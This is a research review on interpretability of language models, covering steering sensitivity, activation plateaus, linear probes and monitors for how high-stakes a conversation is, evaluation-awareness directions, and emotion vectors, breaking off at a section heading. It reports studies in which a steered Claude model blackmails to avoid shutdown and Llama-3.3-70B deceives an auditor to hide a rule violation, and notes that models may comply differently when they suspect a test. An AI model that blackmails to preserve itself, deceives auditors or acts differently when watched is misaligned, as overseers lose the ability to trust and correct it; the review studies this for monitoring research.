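Most work on sensitivity has looked for the directions with the largest effects on the output, in the hope that these are the ones the network uses. Early experiments on GPT-2 by Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to support this. Pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one with similar statistics.

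Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in these baselines. Moving an activation x towards a target t by adding a multiple of t − x also removes part of x, so much of the effect could come from erasing what the model had already computed. They instead added the difference between two other activations and averaged the results over about two million tokens. Pushes then had less effect, and real and random targets differed very little in their effect.

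Researchers had called the errors of sparse autoencoders pathological because replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect copy disturbed GPT-2 much more than a random push of the same length. Compared with the new baseline, the errors looked fairly ordinary, though this varied by layer. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and Lee and Heimersheim's random pushes had more effect when they followed that pattern of variation. A random vector of equal length is therefore a weak control for steering.

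Small pushes to a network's activations often barely change its output, but the output starts to change quickly once the push passes a certain size. Researchers call the flat region an activation plateau. On a plateau, the local derivative can be near zero even though a somewhat larger push would change the answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) therefore treats it as an empirical question how well a local derivative predicts the effect of a larger push. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from autoencoder features lacked plateaus, which suggests that plateaus depend on more than which features are present.

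In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured plateaus in six open-weight models. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network had moved by a set amount. In Gemma-2-9B, for most of the texts tested, rotating towards difference-in-means directions for wealth and gender had more effect at every angle than rotating towards random directions.

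Their main test compares a push along one concept's direction with a push along a blend of two. Let a and b be the parts of the push along the two directions, scaled so that either one ends the plateau when it reaches 1. They model the edge of the plateau as:

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

If the exponent p is 2, only the total length of the push counts, and an even blend ends the plateau at the same length as a pure push. If p is higher, the blend has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The median exponent was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions and 2.19 for autoencoder features, compared with 2.02 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations. The exponent for difference-in-means directions stayed above 2 in all six models, but the effect is small, since at 2.30 an even blend has to be about 5% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think imperfect directions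 make the effect look smaller than it is. In a toy network whose true features they knew, the exponent was 3–3.4, and it fell to 2.3–2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from those features.

Error correction could explain the plateaus. A network can represent more features than its activations have entries if the features' directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then adds small, unwanted amounts to others, and plateaus could remove these while letting full-sized features through. The formula with F can't describe this, because it allows at most as many independent sensitive directions as there are entries. But plateaus could also reflect a more general robustness. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as lying in separate basins, with later layers pulling slightly disturbed activations back and steering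 moving them to another basin.

Researchers could run the same test on a proposed salience direction, and an exponent near 2 would count against it. A higher exponent would not show that the direction tracks importance, since directions for gender and programming languages also have exponents above 2. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

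A network can be much more sensitive to some directions than others, so comparing two steering vectors of the same length may be unfair. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scaled each vector until it caused the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences. They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers of three models. In 59 of 60 combinations, steering favoured directions closer to difference-in-means than probing did, so the gap between probing and steering is not just due to some vectors being more disruptive.

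### Using downstream connections to predict what will steer

A feature affects the output through the later features it connects to, so those connections might show whether changing the feature would change the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with two features in a Claude model, both active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they made more likely. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second mainly connected to later features for colour codes in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

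To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer, and varied the information it received. They scored the rank of the correct feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

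| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The gain is modest and was measured on ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

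The same method helped distinguish several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was a fictional scenario in which the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Steering with that feature led the model to blackmail, but steering with the others did not. Likewise, a feature that is active whenever a text describes high stakes could be connected only to features for discussing those stakes.

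### Why a feature can be active but hardly affect the output

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model. One autoencoder feature was active in 88.4% of sentences about conscientious reactions and 9.6% of sentences about the opposite. But when they steered with it while the model described how it would handle a complex situation, every answer was about staying calm and focused. A feature for extraversion separated its texts less sharply (93.4% and 25.8%), yet steering with it changed the answer from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm".

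The model's answer was already conscientious without steering, which might hide the effect of pushing the feature up, but pushing it down also made little difference. A different conscientiousness feature, at an earlier layer, did change the model's choices on a personality test. The model chose the conscientious option 87% of the time without steering, 90% with the feature pushed up and 83% with it pushed down. Failures like the first feature's were common, and psychologists who reviewed the effects of steering with 723 candidate features judged only 138 of the features to be valid.

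*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two ways training can produce features with so little effect. In pre-caching, the network learns to compute something at one token because the result, passed on through attention, helps predict later tokens. In circuit sharing, a feature is useful at some positions and appears at others as a by-product, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

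Rofin and colleagues tested this on a network trained on Othello moves. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so the network doesn't need them for its next prediction. It still represented them, though less accurately than other squares. When the researchers traced how training had produced the features for these squares, the contribution from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed. In another experiment, they blocked pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories, and the average prediction error rose from 2.53 to 3.29.

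For a finished model, they compare a feature's effects on later tokens with its effect on the next one. They remove the feature at position i and calculate:

Q = (sum of KL divergences for all later tokens) / (KL divergence for the next token)

In Gemma 2 2B, the features with extreme values of Q, both high and low, were disproportionately about code and other formal text.

Sensitivity measured only at the next token can miss information that matters later in the reply. When the parent writes "My daughter is four and weighs 16 kilos", the word after "four" is likely to be much the same whatever the child's age. Changing the age in the activation at that point might barely affect the next-token probabilities, but it could change the dose the model recommends dozens of tokens later. A search for salience would therefore have to add up the KL divergences over the whole reply.

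## Do models represent the stakes of a conversation?

To study stakes, researchers collect judgements of how much is at stake in each text, then train a probe to predict those judgements from a model's activations. Measuring output sensitivity, by contrast, doesn't require deciding which texts are important. The main study of stakes is by McKenzie and colleagues, and two later projects reuse its data.

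### Who decides what counts as high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define high-stakes interactions by their possible real-world consequences, but they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which texts qualified. It gave each text a stakes score and a confidence score, both from 1 to 10. The researchers did not define stakes in the prompt and instructed the model to use "your prior knowledge to make the best judgement". They labeled texts that scored 1–3 for stakes "low stakes" and those that scored 8–10 "high stakes", and dropped texts that scored 4–7 or had low confidence scores.

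GPT-4o also wrote the training texts. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on certain words, so they split the task into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations involving the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, with a set language, length, style and tone. Both teachers sound anxious, although only the first teacher's situation is high-stakes. This produced about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi.

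A classifier that only counted words could still identify the stakes with 88.9% accuracy on the training data. It associated words like "crisis" and "safety" with high stakes, and words like "minor" and "whiskers" with low stakes. The researchers used this classifier to find the most misleading words and removed messages that contained them.

### From token scores to one score

A linear probe scores each token's activation hᵢ as sᵢ = w·hᵢ, so a message of n tokens has n scores. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of combining them into a single number, f, and took σ(f) as the probability of high stakes.

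| Probe | f |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sᵢ |
| Max | The largest sᵢ |
| Max of rolling means | The largest average over 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Σ aᵢsᵢ, with weights aᵢ proportional to exp(c·sᵢ) |
| Attention | Σ aᵢsᵢ, with weights aᵢ proportional to exp(q·hᵢ) |

In both weighted versions, the weights add up to 1. The softmax probe gives extra weight to tokens with high scores. It equals the mean when c is 0 and approaches the max as c grows. The attention probe learns a second vector, q, that determines how much each token counts, so a token can have a high score but little influence. In one message, the word "jammer" had a high score, but q gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

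The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, which a probe misses if it relies on a few tokens. The mean probe, which is a single direction, did almost as well as the attention probe, which uses two vectors.

### How accurate the probes are

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six sets of texts from other sources, again labeled by GPT-4o, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. To check the labels, they scored about 20 texts from each set themselves, with two people scoring each text.

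| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Agreement between two people | Agreement between a person and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving software tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |
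| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these sets. Model size made little difference. Bajwa and Poesio cite averages from the same study of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 for models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same messages, did far worse than the attention probe, so the probes had learned more than a list of alarming words. But the test sets, like the training data, leave out texts with middling stakes. A probe would probably do less well on ordinary conversations, many of which fall in that range.

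The researchers compared the probes with two kinds of language-model monitor. For prompted monitors, they showed a model the conversation and compared the probabilities it gave to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. For fine-tuned monitors, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the synthetic messages. The probes had a higher mean AUROC than all the 1-billion-parameter monitors, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored higher than the probes.

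The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion. This millionfold difference holds only if the system is already running Llama-3.3-70B to answer the user.

The probes catch far fewer high-stakes texts when false alarms have to be rare. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes texts trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe should not act alone where a false alarm affects the user.

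They therefore tested a two-stage monitor. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then scores the k% whose probe scores are closest to the median, where the probe is least certain. The final score for those conversations is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that checked 40% of conversations after the probe did as well as the same model checking all of them without it. Adding the probe improved on every monitor used alone except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that the probe and the monitors tend to make different mistakes. In a real system, the second stage would more likely look for a specific problem than score the stakes again.

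Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting also improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned monitors did not get the same extra data, so this does not show that probes benefit more than other monitors would.

### What the probes respond to

Handwritten test cases show that single words can still mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". Calling a wound "minor" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. Humour could also lower the score, as could putting a harmless request, such as one for a three-day plan for Barcelona, before a dangerous one.

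A project by Wiryadi in January 2026 shows that the probes do not depend on the exact words of the training languages. Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data, and ran the probes without retraining them. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B. The loss in moving from the synthetic messages to realistic texts was much larger, at 6–13%. The probes could still rely on a cue like the concept of an emergency, since a multilingual model may represent "emergency" and its Indonesian equivalent in much the same way.

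Wiryadi also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more common in the probes' errors than in their correct predictions. On Llama, some features were 10–15% more prevalent in the errors, and they loosely matched technical infrastructure and finance. The Gemma autoencoder showed no useful pattern. A loose match in one of two models is worth following up, but it doesn't explain the errors.

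Tone seems to affect the probes less than topic does. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on messages in one tone and tested them on messages in other tones, including casual, polite, angry and vulnerable. Changing the tone had no significant effect on accuracy, so the probes probably aren't detecting an angry or pleading style. This is some evidence that stakes are separate from intensity of expression, but not that they are separate from other kinds of intensity.

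The probes have not been shown to distinguish high stakes from negative valence. The researchers generated situations from 17 themes, including permanent harm, loss of reputation and responsibility for harm. Some themes, such as financial consequences, could involve good or bad outcomes, but none is specifically about large benefits. The paper's abstract also describes high-stakes interactions as ones that might lead to significant harm. The probes could therefore be detecting how bad the outcome might be.

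The Mental Health results are also evidence against a general representation of stakes. The probes did worse there than nearly all the other monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues could not explain why. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every other monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. People often disagreed about the stakes of those prompts, and the researchers suggest language models may also rate them differently from one another. The two best classifiers both relied on Llama-3.3-70B, so the probe may have picked up how that model in particular rates stakes.

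### Does the model use the information?

None of this shows that Llama takes the stakes into account when it replies. Two studies have tried steering with a stakes direction to find out.

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on McKenzie and colleagues' messages, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best AUROC was 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages but 0.774 on the real conversations in Anthropic HH-RLHF. McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored about 0.96 on those conversations with the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged 0.887 across all their test sets with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training messages and left out the formatting tokens, which may hold useful information.

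For steering, they added a difference-in-means direction at layers 6–10, well before layer 20, where they had trained the probes. They scaled it so that a strength of 1 moved the average low-stakes activation exactly onto the average high-stakes one. They then steered the model while it read a low-stakes conversation and asked it whether the conversation was high-stakes. With D as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is:

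E = (D_steered − D_low) / (D_high − D_low)

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model's answer changed as much as it would have for a real high-stakes conversation. In a separate test, the model wrote its own replies while steered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 10 for how urgently they treated the situation and for how coherent they were. On the real conversations, the results were:

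| | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the yes-or-no answer (E) | 0 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| Urgency of the reply | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.38 |
| Coherence of the reply | 6.21 | 5.79 | 3.92 |

Steering changed the model's answers when it was asked about the stakes, but made its replies only slightly more urgent. At the higher strength, the replies also became much less coherent. On the synthetic messages, urgency rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54 at a strength of 2. Each score is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked Claude's scores against human ones.

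The direction can therefore affect behaviour, at least on texts like those used to build it. It is still unclear whether the model normally relies on it, because Bajwa and Poesio steered only low-stakes texts. A more informative experiment would be to remove the direction while the model answers the parent's ibuprofen question and check whether its advice about the dose becomes less careful.

McKenzie and colleagues report some evidence that behaviour varies with stakes, though they measured stakes with GPT-4o's labels rather than activations. In one set of scenarios, where Llama-3.3-70B could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, it deceived the auditor less when the labelled stakes were higher. In two other sets it deceived more when stakes were higher, and two more showed no clear relationship. If a single signal of importance affects honesty, its effect must depend heavily on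 the situation.

### A high-stakes direction in Qwen

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, computed a high-stakes direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting its average middle-layer activation for 50 low-stakes prompts from the average for 50 high-stakes ones. The high-stakes prompts came from a set of questions about break-ups, quitting a job, having children, moving away and large investments. The researchers then added or subtracted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times this vector as the model replied.

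In the reported experiments, adding the vector made replies to low-stakes prompts more cautious, with more disclaimers and words like "carefully". Subtracting it made replies to high-stakes prompts more direct. Both effects grew as more of the vector was added or subtracted.

The sample replies are less convincing. When asked whether a 20-minute walk or some stretching would be better, the steered model gave cautious advice about whether to buy a laptop. The example for the opposite direction uses a prompt about leaving a stable job to become a freelance artist. Even without steering, the model went off topic and told the user to leave an abusive partner. With the vector subtracted, it wrote "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances", which is hardly more direct. When the steered reply also changes the subject, its caution could be a side effect of damage to the text. Counting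 cautious words in on-topic replies, and comparing the results with those for random directions of the same length, would help distinguish such a side effect from a real effect on caution.

Fifty prompts per group is also few for a vector with 3,584 entries. If each entry has a standard deviation of σ among prompts of the same kind, the random error in the difference between the two averages has a typical length of:

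σ √(3584 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 12σ

If the true difference were also 12σ long, the measured vector would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with it. With 500 prompts per group, the cosine would be about 0.95. The true length is unknown, so the actual error could be larger or smaller.

A larger sample from the same five subjects would reduce this error, but the direction could still represent a topic, such as major life decisions or personal advice in general, rather than stakes. A medical or engineering emergency might then score low on it. The prompts have one advantage over McKenzie and colleagues' data, which is that the wider set they came from includes hopeful situations, such as a large inheritance or the joy of having a child, as well as war and abuse. This mix should cancel some of the valence.

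### Stakes, harmfulness and refusal

Many harmful requests are also high-stakes, but the two properties don't always occur together. The parent's question about ibuprofen is high-stakes but entirely proper. A request for a cruel nickname for a colleague is mildly harmful, with much less at stake.

McKenzie and colleagues' results on medical data suggest that their probes do more than detect harmful requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only a low share of high-stakes texts on every test set except MT Samples, which consists of doctors' reports that contain no harmful requests. Results on Anthropic HH-RLHF are less informative because stakes and harmfulness often coincide there. In Bajwa and Poesio's examples, the low-stakes conversation is about a trivia night and the high-stakes one is about stripping a car for parts.

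The refusal direction is a poor substitute for a stakes direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that it controls whether a model refuses, but a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values.

A refusal direction might track grammar instead of danger. Phrases like "I can't" and "Of course" tend to occur in different kinds of text, so a direction built from pairs of them might separate commands from statements and barely respond to what the text is about. "Explain how to pick a lock" and "Explain how to paint a lock" would then get similar readings, while "Locks can be picked with two thin tools" would get a very different one.

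This objection is weaker against the usual method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, compares 450 harmful requests with 450 harmless ones. Since both groups consist largely of instructions, most of the difference between commands and statements should cancel out. But the two groups come from different datasets, so other differences in style could remain.

There is also evidence that models represent harmfulness itself. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a separate harm direction for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measures the cosine similarity between it and the activation on a prompt's last token. For harmful prompts, the similarity was near 0 in roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached at least about 0.4 in the late ones. For harmless prompts, it stayed near 0 on average. The pattern also appeared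 in three other model families. It persisted when prompts were paraphrased, which suggests that the directions track more than grammar.

To separate stakes from harmfulness, researchers could write grammatically matched requests covering all four combinations of high or low stakes and harmful or harmless intent. The ibuprofen question should score higher than the cruel nickname on a stakes direction and lower on a harm direction.

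### Consequences as a way of framing a question

A text can mention consequences without describing large ones. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied how models represent two ways of asking whether an action is acceptable. One version of each question cites a social rule, and the other asks the model to consider "the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi balanced the correct answers so that "acceptable" was equally common under both framings.

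Shi then trained one probe for the framing and another for the answer in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Projections on the framing direction correlated with the framing at 0.88–0.98 and with the answer at 0.03 or less. Steering Qwen with this direction changed how strongly it favoured "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by 1.7 on a log scale, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions.

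The framing probe may have learned little more than the question templates. It correctly classified every held-out question from the same templates, but only 19 of 32 newly written questions, which is not much better than guessing. A simple keyword search got 24 right. When Shi held out one source in which both framings open with nearly the same words, the probe's accuracy fell to 52%.

Even a better framing direction would not measure stakes. "Considering the outcomes, is it acceptable to be five minutes late for lunch?" asks about consequences, but almost nothing is at stake, while a rule against leaving a child in a hot car protects a life. Shi varied the framing but not the stakes. The results still suggest a way to check stakes probes. People probably mention outcomes more often in serious situations, so a probe could detect the framing instead of the stakes. A good stakes probe should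 give the same reading when someone rewrites a question from one framing to the other.

### Stakes and the suspicion of being tested

If a model takes a conversation for a test, the text may describe a serious situation while the model's answer has no real consequences. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found a linear signal of test-awareness in several reasoning models and steered the models towards or away from it. They warn that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real-world consequences seem absent. That would connect test-awareness to stakes, but they did not measure stakes separately. No published study appears to have probed for both together.

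Probes for stakes and for test awareness already exist for the same model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes difference-in-means probes that distinguish testing from deployment, trained on six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the abstract of the same study, identifies the model as Llama-3.3-70B, which McKenzie and colleagues also used for their stakes probes. According to the abstract, the test-awareness probes also worked on realistic testing and deployment prompts. To compare the two directions, researchers would have to retrain one set of probes, because the test-awareness probes read each layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream.

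Researchers could rewrite a parent's question about a child's medicine as an exam question: "A four-year-old weighs 16 kilos. What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen?" The situation described is much the same, but nobody will take the medicine. Both versions should score similarly if a direction tracks the stakes described in the text, while the exam version should score lower if it tracks the real consequences of the model's answer. McKenzie and colleagues labeled the situation described, so their probes would probably give both versions similar scores.

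It would be harder to measure test-awareness reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a direction built from only 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as normal use. At the last token, this direction separated the two settings best in the middle or later layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers.

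*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports weaker results for directions of this kind. The task was to predict, just before a model began reasoning, whether the model would output a particular marker. Four contrastive directions had median AUROCs of 0.45–0.56 across four benchmarks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but did not generalize to the others. The best of all ten probes had a median of 0.661.

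## Is intensity represented separately from good and bad?

Psychologists often describe an emotion with two numbers, one for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and one for arousal, or intensity. Terror and sadness are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and sadness is low. If a language model had a separate direction for arousal, intense good news and intense bad news would both score high on it, as they should on a measure of salience.

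Arousal would still be a poor measure of importance in some cases. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B rated emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. It gave annoyance an arousal of 0.68, grief 0.20 and sadness −0.60. A direction that matched these ratings would rank a minor annoyance, such as a late delivery, above a death in the family.

Arousal also tends to rise as emotions become more strongly positive or negative. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, describe a V-shaped version of the model, with neutral emotions at the bottom and positive and negative ones on the two arms. They found a similar shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained classifiers on the activations to tell pairs of emotions apart in Reddit comments, then mapped the emotions using each classifier's accuracy as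 the distance between its pair. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But they compared the whole map with the ratings at once, so an accurate valence axis could account for much of the match.

### The emotion map in Claude

Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with 171 emotion words. Claude wrote twelve short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then computed a vector for each emotion e:

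vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σ μₖ

μₑ is the average over the stories for emotion e, and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. Finally, the researchers removed the main components of variation among emotionally neutral texts.

The first principal component of these vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components. Anthropic was not surprised by the result and expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure.

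Subtracting the average over all emotions removes from this map any signal they share equally. For example, a general signal that something emotional is happening might rise by the same amount for every emotional story, happy or sad, compared with a shopping list. That signal would then be part of every μ, so the subtraction would cancel it. The vectors can still show that rage is more intense than nostalgia.

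*Whether, Not Which* (2026) comes closer to testing for such a signal, because it separates detecting whether a text is emotional from identifying which emotion it expresses. The texts include clinical vignettes without emotional keywords. In Llama-8B, probes had a peak AUROC of at least 0.98 on each of two sets of texts, and 0.90–0.92 when trained on one set and tested on the other. The base and chat versions gave similar results. But grief, terror and rage clustered most strongly by direction, while ecstasy and amazement showed the weakest clustering or the reverse pattern. The signal may therefore track bad events better than good ones.

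### How well the arousal axis replicates

Two projects repeated the analysis on open-weight models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the base version of Gemma 2 27B and a new set of stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* covers two smaller models and uses stories that those models wrote.

| Model | Stories per emotion | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
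|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The figures for the two smaller models come from their best layers and the better of two sets of stories. With the other set, written by Apertus, neither model's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.21. Hollowell reports a much better figure for arousal but does not count arousal as replicated, because the result held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions.

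Nine stories per emotion may be too few. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. With eight stories on each side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93, but two vectors for the same pair, built from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was 0.91–0.93. An analysis of 171 emotions pools many stories, which should reduce this noise, but the noise would still affect a weaker axis like arousal most.

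One of Hollowell's results supports the arousal axis. Gemma's token embeddings, which carry no context, gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. The arousal correlation grew to 0.67 by layer 31 of 46. Vocabulary therefore explains less of the arousal axis than of the valence axis, and the network seems to compute much of it from context. Both large studies used stories written by Claude, though, so their results may partly reflect how Claude writes intense scenes.

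### Why the dosage test comes closest to a stakes reading

In Anthropic's Tylenol test, the reading for "afraid" rose with the stated dose. This is the study's closest measure of stakes, because changing the number changes how much is at stake while almost every word stays the same. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors reproduced much of the other evidence about emotions, but they cannot test prompts like these. Barenholtz names such graded scenarios as one of the places where evidence about the model itself is most likely to be found.

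Anthropic also ran a version in which the user feels "really great", has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and wants help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts at the digit that differs. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was largest on the colon just before Claude's reply. The user sounds equally happy in both prompts, so the reading must reflect the danger and not the user's mood.

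Even so, "afraid" and "terrified" combine bad valence with high arousal. Llama's ratings from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* can illustrate the problem. They put fear at (−0.70, 0.80), sadness at (−0.80, −0.60) and joy at (0.90, 0.87), with valence first. If each emotion vector pointed to its rating, two different changes in the activation would have these effects:

| Change in the activation | Fear reading | Sadness reading | Joy reading |
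|---|---|---|---|
| Valence falls by 1 | +0.70 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Arousal rises by 1 | +0.80 | −0.60 | +0.87 |

The fear reading rises by a similar amount whether the model represents a situation as worse or as more intense. The sadness and joy readings would show which change had occurred, though real emotion vectors lie only partly in the plane defined by valence (good or bad) and arousal (intensity). A more direct test would vary one number that makes bad news worse and another that makes good news better, then check whether a single arousal direction rises with both.

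*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. Hong used six templates, each containing a number, and read four emotions from each ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm"), which gave 24 trends. Nineteen went in the expected direction, and 20 had a rank correlation stronger than 0.7, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. Hong describes the readings as cosines, but they range from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must be between −1 and 1. They are probably unscaled projections, which would have the same signs as the cosines.

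Steering did not replicate as well. In Claude, adding an emotion vector to an activity's description usually made the activity more popular if that emotion went with popular activities. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's steering effect and its association with popular activities was 0.85. In Llama, it was −0.96, and only three emotions shifted preferences in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama avoid unsafe activities much more strongly, which lowered the average. But the shifts in Llama were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the average Elo score by 4.6 points, while steering with "blissful" in Claude raised it by 212.

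### A fear direction that may be something else

A small amateur experiment on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, shows how easy it is to mislabel a direction. The experimenter wrote 40 pairs of prompts without emotional words, such as the edge of a rooftop and the edge of a meadow, or a parking garage at midnight and a living room at sunset. The candidate fear direction was the difference between the model's average activations on the frightening prompts and on the calm ones.

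On ten held-out pairs, the scores for the frightening and calm prompts did not overlap at any of the 12 layers, and their averages differed by 1.5–1.9 standard deviations. Steering was much less convincing. Weak steering turned an answer about a roommate's private messages into a story of romantic betrayal, and stronger steering made GPT-2 repeat phrases like "I was so confused".

The frightening prompts are worse, more intense and more dangerous than the calm ones, so the direction could track valence, arousal or threat. The experimenter acknowledges that it might be arousal or threat. It could also track setting, since the frightening prompts use places such as garages and rooftops, the calm ones use places such as meadows and living rooms, and the two groups already separated at the first layer. Adding a roller coaster, which is exciting but safe, and a quiet funeral, which is sad but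 not frightening, would help distinguish these explanations. *The Pain Axis* uses intense positive experiences as a similar control for pain.

### What steering with arousal does

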